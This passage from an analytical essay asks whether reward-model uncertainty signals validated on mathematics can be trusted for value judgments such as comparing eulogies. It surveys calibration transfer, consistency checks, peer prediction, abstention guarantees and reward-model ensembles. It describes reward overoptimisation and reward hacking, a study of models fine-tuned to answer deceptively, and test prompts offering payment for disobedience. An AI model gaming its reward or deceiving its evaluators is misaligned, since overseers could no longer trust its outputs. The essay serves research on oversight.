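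Another reply is that hindsight can check value judgments. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), points out that a layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The closest equivalent in ethics is a change in settled opinion. Most people now agree with the early opponents of slavery, whom many of their contemporaries dismissed, and someone whose views often anticipated later opinion in this way has earned some trust. This check is weaker than an eclipse because later opinion is also a value judgment and could be wrong, though for a constructivist it is a better check. It also takes generations, which is too long for a developer who usually has to decide within weeks.

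Testing advisers on cases where nearly everyone agrees exposes a few terrible ones, but almost everyone else passes, so we cannot use it to pick the best adviser for a hard case.

A reward model's record on mathematics is like the ethics adviser's record on logic and facts. It supports trusting the uncertainty signal to flag a eulogy that gets a date wrong or contradicts itself. It gives much less support for trusting the signal where competent people still disagree after correcting all such mistakes, and the signal could flag nothing there for the reason McGrath and Cholbi give.

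Developers have an advantage over Cholbi's advice-seeker because they can ask a reward model the same question in a thousand different wordings and record its confidence each time, which would be impractical with a human adviser. But a person can listen to an adviser's reasons and see for themselves that the advice is right, and then it no longer matters whether the adviser is an expert. A confidence score of 0.9 comes with no reasons, so the user has to take it on trust.

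### Whether people's confidence carries over

Psychologists have tested whether people whose confidence is accurate on one kind of task also have accurate confidence on another, which is what a developer wants to know about a reward model. Their usual measure, metacognitive efficiency, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusted for their skill at the task, so it measures discrimination rather than calibration.

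*Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) reports a meta-analysis of behavioural studies. People who were good at judging their own accuracy with one sense, such as sight, tended to be good at it with others. But the analysis found no correlation between how well people judged their own perception and how well they judged their own memory, though the researchers warn that many of the studies may have been too small to detect one. In brain imaging, some signals of confidence were common to different tasks and others were specific to one.

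Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study, *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, in which 181 people did tasks testing memory for recently learned material, general knowledge, visual perception and executive function (the planning and control of one's own thinking). This time metacognitive efficiency correlated across the four tasks, which suggests that people have some general ability to tell when they are wrong, and that the earlier studies may have been too small to show it.

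A correlation of this kind compares people with one another. The equivalent for reward models would be that the models with the best uncertainty signals on mathematics also tend to have the best ones on eulogies. That could help a developer choose between ten reward models, but it would not show that verdicts given at 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten on eulogies, because all ten models could be far too confident there and still keep their order.

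Training studies address calibration more directly. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and state how likely they were to be right. In the main experiment, they completed 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

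In later tests, the improvement carried over modestly to questions that were harder or easier, covered other topics, or had four possible answers instead of two. It did not carry over to estimating unknown quantities by giving ranges of values, or to judging whether a handwriting sample came from Europe or America.

People improved quickly, which suggests they mostly learned a simple correction, such as stating lower confidence, although the experiments did not establish this. Such a correction helps wherever people are overconfident by a similar amount, but it would fail where confidence is wrong in some other way, as may have happened with the handwriting samples. It resembles the one-parameter correction that lowered the average error of judge models when Afrin and Shihab fitted it on other domains.

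More recent evidence is more favourable to transfer. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave people eight sessions of a visual task. A group of 29 got feedback on how accurate their confidence was, and a control group of 32 got feedback only on their answers. Compared with the control group, the first group's confidence became better calibrated by the Brier score. The gain extended to new images and to a memory test they had never practised. Part of it came from a change in people's overall confidence, and part from a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

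Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that training a judge model for calibration on checkable tasks will somewhat improve its calibration on others, as it did for Damani and colleagues' model on trivia and science questions. The results also suggest that the gain will shrink as the tasks become less alike and may disappear when the form of the judgment changes. Calibration learned by choosing between two answers to a science question therefore seems more likely to transfer to choosing between two eulogies, which has the same form, than to scoring on an open scale.

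People are an imperfect guide to reward models because they get feedback on their judgments of taste and conduct throughout their lives. Someone who gives a clumsy eulogy sees the mourners' faces and may be less sure of himself next time. A reward model gets only the feedback in its developer's labels. The experiments on people, like those on models, also compare one checkable task with another.

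## Partial tests where no answer key exists

A developer who cannot mark verdicts on eulogies as right or wrong can still run tests that bear on the transfer premise. The value of a test depends on how often a bad signal would pass it. Suppose the developer is 50% confident in the premise, and a signal passes some test 90% of the time if the premise is true and 60% of the time if it is false. A pass then raises the developer's confidence to 60%, while a fail lowers it to 20%. Several of the available tests are also more informative when a signal fails than when it passes, because a signal can pass them without tracking error.

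### Holding out whole domains

The most direct test is to fit and validate the uncertainty signal on mathematics and code, then test it on a domain that is closer to value judgments but still has answers. Candidates include legal questions that courts have settled, diagnoses that later examinations confirmed, and questions in applied ethics on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether doctors may experiment on patients without telling them. The developer must not adjust anything after seeing the new domain, because no such adjustment will be possible on tasks without an answer key, such as writing eulogies.

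If verdicts on law with a confidence of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, that would disprove the claim that the signal works for every subject. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, especially in ethics, because settled questions tend to be easy. If a judge model gets 98 of 100 such questions right, there are only two errors to detect, and a signal that gave 0.98 to every verdict would look perfectly calibrated. The test also leaves out contested questions, where people most need a signal.

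Clymer and colleagues applied this method to reward models in GENIES, their 2023 testbed. They built 69 pairs of source and target datasets, trained a reward model based on LLaMA-30B to pick the better of two responses in the source, and measured how well it picked in the target. Its average accuracy on the targets was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then kept 15 hard and varied pairs as a benchmark. In one, the source was visual puzzles and the target was US history. In another, the better answer was the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target. In a third, the model learned from ordinary instructions and then judged responses to prompts that offered a reward, such as $100, for disobeying.

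| Method | Accuracy when trained on the target itself | Improvement over the baseline after training on the source (48% is the most possible) | Calibration error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.94 | 4% | 0.37 |
| Mass mean shift | 0.86 | 12% | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | −1% | 0.01 |

(The baseline picks whichever response a language model finds more likely. Mass mean shift scores a response by how far its hidden states lie along the line from the average bad response to the average good one.)

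Standard fine-tuning got 94% of the pairs right with labels from the target, but barely improved on the baseline without them. Even mass mean shift, the best method, did about as well as chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy over five bins, so 0.30 is very poor. Random guessing scored best on that measure, because a guesser who reports 50% every time is right half the time. A developer running a held-out test therefore has to measure discrimination too.

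Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 pairs partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so the benchmark shows how badly transfer can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The pair most like the developer's problem tests transfer from mathematics to Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where the better comment is the one with more upvotes. Its labels are doubtful. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time for ChangeMyView. A low score there could mean that the reward model generalised badly or that upvotes are a poor measure of a good argument. Any held-out domain close to matters of taste is likely to have this problem.

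A developer could reduce the compute these tests need by trying many held-out domains on a small model first. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.74. Nobody knows how far the correlation extends beyond a tenfold difference in size.

Later studies have mostly tested smaller steps. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easier competition mathematics and used them to score solutions to harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right on a standard test when a reward model picked the best of its 1,024 attempts at each problem. This result measures the reward model's skill, not its uncertainty. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested calibration by fitting a correction on one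 set of mathematics questions and applying it to another. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, improved calibration on a harder version of the set, but corrections fitted on the harder version generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. Transfer in one direction is therefore poor evidence for transfer in the other, and a developer does not know whether eulogies are harder or easier to judge than mathematics.

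*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) comes closer to the developer's situation. It trained models to state their confidence on mathematics and code, where a program could check the answers, and also evaluated them on other tasks. But it acknowledges that this setup does not fully capture domains where correctness is ambiguous, such as summaries and dialogue. For ethics, the nearest result is from Ying and colleagues, who found that probes fitted on facts also identified uncontested good conduct. That result does not concern a judge's confidence in its own verdicts.

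Testing several held-out domains could show a trend that a single domain can't. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* leaves open how overconfidence changes as the criteria for success become more subjective. A developer could order held-out domains from objective to subjective, perhaps code, then law, then predicting which of two short stories a prize jury preferred. If the calibration error doubled at each step, it would be reasonable to expect a larger error on tasks with no answer key, such as judging eulogies. If the error stayed flat, that would be some evidence for the transfer premise, and stronger evidence than a pass in any one domain.

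### Waiting for outcomes

Strategic judgments often contain a forecast that can be checked later. A developer can ask a judge model for the probability that each of two pricing plans will lose the firm a tenth of its customers within a year, rather than asking which plan is better, and score the answers a year later. Thirty forecasts at a confidence of 0.9 are enough to reveal a large error, because about 27 should come true if the signal is calibrated and about 19 if the real rate is 62%. Reliably distinguishing a real rate of 90% from one of 80% takes a hundred or more forecasts.

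Developers can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but that the model has never seen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Future-as-Label*. The models made forecasts using only information from before each event, and the training reward scored the forecasts against what happened. The paper reports that this improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on real-world forecasting benchmarks.

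Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) found in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that rewarding single outcomes can also make calibration worse. They trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. The Brier score is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, so in theory the training should work, but each game ends in a win or a loss, which is a very noisy guide to a probability.

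Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and one forecast gives it 0.7 while another gives it 0.6. The 0.7 forecast has the better Brier score by 0.07 if the team wins, but the 0.6 forecast does better by 0.13 if it loses. On average the 0.7 forecast is ahead by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 such games before that lead is twice its standard error. Singh and colleagues also found that training on these rewards corrupted the model's written reasoning.

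They replaced the single result with the share of past teams that won from a similar position, and kept the training from changing the reasoning. A small 7-billion-parameter model then became as well calibrated as the betting market. This method needs many comparable cases, which football has but business strategy usually lacks, since a firm may leave a given market only once.

Damani and colleagues improved calibration with a reward much like the Brier score, but each of their questions had a fixed right answer, unlike a football game, which can end either way from the same position. Strategic judgments involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, whether customers leave may depend partly on facts the model could have worked out and partly on luck.

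The noise does less harm when developers use outcomes only for testing, because they can average over all the forecasts. But *OpenForecaster*, which describes training models to answer open-ended forecasting questions, points out that even bad reasoning can lead to a correct guess on yes-or-no questions. Lucky guesses are less likely when a question has many possible answers.

A signal that passed on mathematics but failed on forecasts would be in serious doubt, because nobody disputes the standard of correctness in either. If it passed on both, the developer could trust it more on the factual part of a strategic judgment. The signal would remain untested on whether the firm should have cared more about its workers than its profits, and on how the plan the firm rejected would have turned out. A chain of forty shops could partly test a rejected price rise by raising prices in twenty shops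 chosen at random and comparing them with the rest.

### Consistency

Some rules for confidence apply to any subject, so a developer can check them on value judgments without knowing the right answers. If one of two eulogies, A and B, must be better, the probabilities that A is better and that B is better should add up to 1. The probability that A is both better and more truthful should not exceed the probability that it is better. Equivalent wordings of a question should get the same answer.

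A failure gives a firm result. Take all the eulogy pairs on which a judge model has a confidence of 0.9 under two equivalent wordings, and suppose that on 25% of them the verdict changes with the wording. Exactly one of the two contradictory verdicts on each of those pairs is right. Even if every other verdict is right, accuracy across the two wordings cannot exceed 87.5%, so the judge is overconfident on eulogies. More generally, if a share *f* of the verdicts changes,

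$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

This requires only that one eulogy in each pair is better by the developer's standard. The test is most useful when a developer runs it on both verifiable tasks and value judgments. If 2% of the verdicts given with 0.9 confidence changed on mathematics and 25% changed on eulogies, the developer would know without an answer key that 0.9 means different things in the two. Huang found gaps of up to 91 points between equivalent moral questions, which suggests that some judge models would fail the test.

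Passing the test is much weaker evidence. A judge that always gave 0.9 to the longer eulogy and 0.1 to the shorter one, under every wording, would satisfy all these rules and could still be wrong half the time. The rules only constrain how the probabilities relate to each other, and checking whether they are accurate requires an answer key.

Some reward models pass consistency checks by construction. A model that computes its probabilities from score gaps always gives A and B probabilities that add up to 1. Because the gaps add, if it prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 0.73 each, it must prefer A to C with a probability of 0.88. A developer learns nothing from checking these rules on such a model, although rewording the prompt can still change its scores.

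GENIES offers some evidence that consistency guarantees little. One of the methods it tested, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It looks for a direction in a model's hidden states along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get probabilities that add up to 1. When the method was applied directly to the 15 target datasets, the direction it found picked the better response 53% of the time. The method did do better than the others on the larger set of examples built to expose bad generalisation. For a similar reason, developers who train a judge to be consistent can no longer use consistency as a test, because the judge can easily achieve it by applying a crude rule everywhere.

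### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A more ambitious idea is to estimate the error rate from how often models disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. In one set of experiments with 10,000 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights mislabeled 33.7% of the test images and disagreed on 30.7%. The two rates roughly matched across many network designs. If the same held for reward models judging eulogies, a developer could estimate their error rate by training two and counting the pairs of eulogies on which they chose differently.

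Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, when the ensemble is calibrated. Take all the eulogy pairs on which a share *q* of the ensemble's members choose A. Two members drawn at random disagree if one chooses A and the other B, which has a probability of

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, A is the better eulogy in a share *q* of these pairs. A random member is wrong if A is better and it chose B, or the reverse. The probability of that is 2*q*(1 − *q*), the same as the probability that two random members disagree. With *q* = 0.8, both are 32%. But if A is better in only half of these pairs, two random members still disagree 32% of the time, while a random member is wrong 50% of the time.

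A simple count shows where the assumption enters. When two models choose different eulogies, exactly one is wrong, so if *D* is the share of pairs on which they disagree and *B* is the share on which both are wrong, their average error is

$$\frac{D}{2} + B.$$

This equals *D* only if *B* is half of *D*. The developer can observe *D*, but needs an answer key to observe *B*. If all the raters shared a preference for length, *B* would rise and *D* would not change. The average error is therefore at least half the disagreement, but even complete agreement among the raters sets no upper limit on it.

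Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular because checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this, though they think calibration is a fair assumption when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even on familiar data, and it was worse overall on images partly drawn from another source.

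In those experiments, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the theory does not explain. Jiang and colleagues also found that when the networks were pretrained on a large image collection, the disagreement and error rates stayed close for many shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The three exceptions included the shifts in both directions between photographs and sketches. These results are evidence that disagreement can help rank which judgments to recheck, at least in image classification, but they are weaker evidence that a 10% disagreement rate on eulogies means a 10% error rate.

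The result also depends on which models are compared. YaJie Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained models to say when evidence fails to support a causal claim. Two sessions of model raters agreed on all 160 answers they rated in the main test. But the automatic judge that supplied the training reward rated 56.2% of a control model's answers correct, while the raters rated 5.0% correct. Yin did not record which models did the rating and had no human experts check the ratings, so the sessions may have agreed because the same model did the rating in both.

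### Scoring answers against other answers

Economists have designed payment schemes that encourage people to answer honestly when nobody can check the answers. Without such a scheme, people lose nothing by answering carelessly. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers help to predict other people's, so they earn less for careless answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea for language models. One model, the source, gives an answer. Another, the target, answers the same question, and a third, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's. The source receives

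$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Suppose two judge models, a source and a target, compare pairs of eulogies, and each independently picks the better one 80% of the time. They then agree 68% of the time. Before seeing the source's verdict, the expert gives the target an even chance of choosing A or B. Afterwards, it gives a 68% chance that the target will make the same choice as the source. The source scores log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the target agrees, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if it doesn't.

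| What the source does | Average payoff | How often the source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own impression | 0.07 | 80% |
| Chooses at random | −0.07 | 50% |
| Reports the opposite of its impression | −0.21 | 20% |
| Prefers the longer eulogy, as the target does, when length has nothing to do with merit | 0.69 | 50% |

The scheme works in the first three rows, where honesty scores highest. In the last row, the two judges always agree, and an expert that has learned this predicts the target's choice with certainty. These judges score log 2, about ten times what two good judges score, although their verdicts are no more accurate than chance. A third judge that ignored length and was always right would score zero when paired with either of them, because its choices would not help the expert predict theirs.

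This does not contradict the theorem behind the scheme. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Under that assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Honest reporting means giving one's own impression, so judges who sincerely prefer longer answers are being honest when they favor them. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different starting beliefs, provided the pool is large and everyone's beliefs are drawn from the same distribution. But a larger pool does not remove a bias that everyone in it shares.

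Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. Retraining the model on peer-prediction scores from an expert of only 135 million parameters restored most of its lost accuracy. Scores from an ordinary judge model of 7 billion parameters worked less well. The ordinary judge did worse than guessing when it evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times.

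The questions covered 85 domains, including law, medicine and philosophy, but each had an answer that a rule could check. The researchers hid these answers during training and used them to measure accuracy. All the evidence that the method works without an answer key therefore comes from questions that have one. Using it for eulogies relies on the same inference from checkable to uncheckable tasks that it was supposed to test. Qiu and colleagues also leave open most of the problem of collusion, in which participants coordinate on false answers.

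The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can sometimes catch an error most people make. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters prefer the plainer eulogy and the typical prediction was 20%, that choice scores log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and the more popular one scores −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may say yes, but those who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. They predict many yes answers, so "no" is more common than predicted. This works only if someone in the pool knows the right answer and knows that the others don't. A pool of reward models trained on the same raters may contain no such member.

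Reciprocal scoring, a method from forecasting research, scores two groups on how well each predicts the other's answer. If a group expects the other to think carefully, its best strategy is to think carefully too. But if each group expects the other to choose the longer eulogy, both will predict that and score perfectly.

A developer could use any of these schemes to test an uncertainty signal by checking whether low-confidence verdicts also earn low payoffs. If they do on mathematics but not on eulogies, the signal probably works differently on the two. If they do on both, the signal at least predicts which verdicts other judges share. That is useful if the standard of correctness is expert consensus or majority vote, but much less useful if the developer fears that the experts and the majority are wrong.

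### Whether doubt predicts second thoughts

If the standard is considered judgment, the most relevant test is whether the signal predicts which judgments people change after thinking longer. The developer first asks people for a quick verdict on each of several hundred pairs of eulogies, plans or moral cases, and records the reward model's verdict and confidence on each pair. The same people then get time, further facts and the best arguments for each side, and give a second verdict. The signal passes if the reward model agrees with the second verdicts as often as its confidence implies, and if people change their verdicts most often on the pairs where its confidence was low.

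None of the work on reward-model uncertainty cited above includes this test, though someone may have run it. It would be slow and expensive, because participants take far longer to deliberate carefully than to click an answer.

The test would need two comparisons. People sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so a second group would have to answer twice without deliberating in between. Suppose deliberation changes 35 of the 100 quick verdicts where the model's uncertainty was highest and 10 of the 100 where it was lowest. If the second group changes 27 and 8, most of the apparent success comes from people wavering on close calls. The model's uncertainty should also predict changes better than the split in the first vote does. The verdict on a pair that divides people 55 to 45 is more likely to change than the verdict on one that divides them 95 to 5, and a developer can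 see that without a reward model.

The hardest and most informative tests of the signal are pairs where careful reading reverses a preference that most raters share at first. Suppose 95% of people prefer the longer of two eulogies at a glance, but only 40% still do after reading both slowly. A reward model trained on quick choices would have learned the first preference. If the signal gave low confidence here, it would be detecting an error that almost all the raters shared, which is strong evidence for premise 4. High confidence would be direct evidence that the record on mathematics does not carry over to judgments of this kind. A typical sample may contain only a handful of such reversals, so the researchers would have to look for them deliberately, for example by choosing pairs that differ greatly in length or polish.

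The result would depend on how people deliberated. Participants who read only arguments written by the model under test might come to agree with its verdicts, which would make the signal look better than it is. Someone independent would therefore have to choose the arguments. The test would also not detect a prejudice that people still held after a week of careful thought.

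## How much transfer each use of the uncertainty requires

Developers can use a reward model's uncertainty signal in at least three ways. They can send the least certain verdicts to human reviewers, accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and abstain on the rest, or subtract the uncertainty from the reward while training a language model. Each use requires a different property of the signal to carry over from verifiable tasks, such as mathematics, to value judgments, such as judging eulogies.

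| Use | What has to carry over | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing verdicts for human review | Low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often than average | Reviewers find no more errors than in a random sample, or fewer if the ranking is reversed |
| Accepting verdicts above a threshold | Verdicts above the threshold are right as often as the developer expects | Extra errors get through without anyone checking them |
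| Subtracting uncertainty from the reward | The signal is high wherever the reward is too high, including on answers that appear only during training | Training steers the language model towards confident errors |

### Useful for review, unsafe as a threshold

Suppose a judge model gives each verdict one of three confidence levels, and each level matched its accuracy on mathematics. The judge then compares 1,000 pairs of eulogies. (The figures are invented.)

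| Confidence | Eulogy verdicts | Errors the developer expects | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 165 | 345 |

The error rate still rises from 25% to 40% to 50% as confidence falls, so the ranking still holds. The AUROC is 0.62, compared with 0.75 on mathematics for the same mix of confidence levels. Reviewers with time for 200 verdicts would cover 100 errors by checking the 200 least certain, compared with about 69 by checking 200 at random. This gain does not depend on any of the confidence numbers being right.

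A developer who instead accepts every verdict at 0.95 confidence expects 25 errors and gets 125. The extra errors are hard to notice because nobody checks the accepted verdicts.

Uncertainty can fail to meet even the modest requirement for review. Active learning uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label next, a task similar to choosing verdicts for review. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble-based active learning for language reward models did no better than random selection, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. A reversed ranking, like those that some probes produced on new datasets, would do worse than random selection.

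The developer can protect against this by having reviewers use some of their time to check verdicts drawn at random. In the example, 150 of the least certain verdicts plus 50 random ones from the rest would contain about 91 errors instead of 100. If the random verdicts are wrong as often as the least certain ones, the ranking has not carried over.

### When reviewers share the model's bias

Review helps only if the reviewers recognise errors. Suppose the 200 least certain verdicts include 100 errors, and the reviewers correct 80 of them but wrongly overturn 20 of the 100 right verdicts. The net gain is 60 right verdicts. Now suppose 40 of the errors come from a preference for long eulogies that the reviewers share with the reward model. The reviewers confirm all 40, correct 48 of the other 60, and still overturn 20 right verdicts, so the net gain falls to 28. If 75 of the errors came from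 this preference, the net gain would be zero.

Most errors of this kind would probably not reach the reviewers, because a model that learned the same bias from similar raters will usually put them in the group at 0.95. If the developer later adds the reviewed verdicts to the training data, they will reinforce the bias. Reviewers who read slowly, come from a different population or know the family have a better chance of catching it.

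A single reviewer also tends to be least reliable on the least certain verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, collected three to five human votes on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. Where their judge models had abstained, an average of 81.5% of voters sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% where the judges had given a verdict. This suggests that the judges' uncertainty helps identify contested cases, and that a developer should get several opinions on each.

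### What an abstention guarantee covers

Jung and colleagues also show how to set a threshold without assuming that the confidence numbers are accurate. The developer collects a calibration set, usually 500 comparisons that people have voted on, and starts with a very strict threshold such as 0.999. Among the comparisons above it, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before this limit exceeds the rate they will tolerate.

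For example, suppose the target is 90% agreement, 100 comparisons lie above the threshold, and the judge disagrees with people on four of them. The upper limit, at 90% certainty, is about 8%, so the threshold passes. With eight disagreements the limit is about 13%, so the threshold fails even though the observed agreement is 92%. For the final threshold *λ* and a tolerated rate *α*, the theorem guarantees that

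$$P(\text{judge agrees with the majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration set (the researchers' setting).

The experiments show why this step matters. One test, on a set of votes from the Chatbot Arena website, took GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value and accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85. This kept 95.2% of the verdicts but reached 85% agreement with the votes in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data. The paper's method, which starts with cheaper judges and passes hard cases to stronger ones, reached 85% agreement in 91% of splits and gave a verdict on 63.2% of the comparisons.

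A better signal lets the judge answer more often. Jung and colleagues showed the judge examples of several annotators' past choices and averaged its predictions of how each would vote. This cut GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error on one chat benchmark from 0.22 to 0.10. These judge models are old, but the guarantee does not depend on which judge is used.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration comparisons and the later ones are random draws from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The method still met its targets in over 90% of splits. But the kinds of question and the source of the votes were the same on both sides, so this was a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to eulogies. In the earlier example, where misled verdicts rose from 5% to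 40%, a threshold certified at 90% on mathematics would let through verdicts that are right only 62% of the time. This would not contradict the theorem, because its assumption would not hold.

Mixing a few eulogies into the calibration set does not solve the problem, because the guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts, and good results on ordinary chat can offset poor ones on eulogies. If the developer's standard is the majority vote, they can collect 500 votes on pairs of eulogies and calibrate on those, so the guarantee doesn't have to transfer between domains. It then covers agreement with the voters, including any bias they share. If the standard is considered judgment, the calibration set needs several hundred verdicts people reached after careful thought, which is expensive but possible.

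### Why training makes the heaviest demand

In training, developers usually combine an ensemble's scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

| Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 from every member | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
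| 3 from every member | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The average ranks the answer in the top row above the one in the middle row, even though one member scored the top answer −2. The two cautious rules reverse that order. But if the answer in the bottom row is bad and all five members overrate it, every rule ranks it first.

Hahami and colleagues prove that the three rules are versions of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

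where *β* controls how cautious the rule is. A very large *β* gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula gives the average minus the variance divided by 2*β*. They add that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's real epistemic uncertainty, and that the weight developers choose by trial and error may partly be correcting for poor calibration. If so, a weight chosen on mathematics corrects for poor calibration on mathematics, and may be wrong for eulogies.

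Reviewers and thresholds deal with answers that already exist, whereas training changes the answers in response to the reward. Suppose one draft eulogy in 100 is a bad one that the reward model scores above every good draft, with low uncertainty. Only 1% of randomly tested drafts would show this error, so the developer might reasonably ignore it. But if the reward model picks the best of 100 drafts, such a draft will win on 63% of prompts, and with 500 drafts it will win on 99%. Subtracting uncertainty from the reward does not remove these drafts, because it mainly lowers the scores of less certain ones. Reinforcement learning also makes the language model produce the winning kind of draft more often.

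Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage. If a reward model picks the best of *K* answers, then apart from a constant for each prompt, the expected amount by which it overrates the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where *v* measures the variance of the ensemble's average error. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises this limit by 41%. Adding judges lowers *v* only as far as their errors are independent, and in the researchers' test four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The result assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. For a search that reacts to earlier scores, it also assumes that the errors stay this well behaved at every step, and Afrin and Shihab warn that this can fail when a language model trains against the judges.

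A good record on mathematics does not by itself justify using the uncertainty signal in training, even for mathematics, because the signal was validated on answers that had not been optimised against the reward model. If the signal is used to train a model to write eulogies, it must remain reliable both on a new subject and on answers chosen for their high reward-model scores.

### What the ensemble experiments found

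Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early and optimistic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences. The members of each ensemble shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

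They then used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, ensembles improved the large model's final score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Averaging the members' scores still caused overoptimisation, where the ensemble's score keeps rising while the true score falls, but taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and it made the final model worse.

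The simulated raters' labels contained only random errors, so the experiment left out systematic bias, which ensembles cannot reveal.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and found more reasons for doubt. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

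Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. In Reddit summarisation, the summaries they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when the members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Subtracting the ensemble's spread from its average score made little difference.

Even the best ensembles rewarded some undesirable changes in the answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the data, where all the members extrapolate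 in the same wrong way. A developer can check eulogies for such changes without an answer key by comparing their length and format before and after training, but this only catches changes in features that somebody thinks to measure.

More recent work largely confirms this mixed picture. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined verdicts of several judge models. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but it still kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. The researchers could detect the fall because those problems have answers to check against, but they would have seen only the rising reward on a task without such answers, such as writing eulogies.

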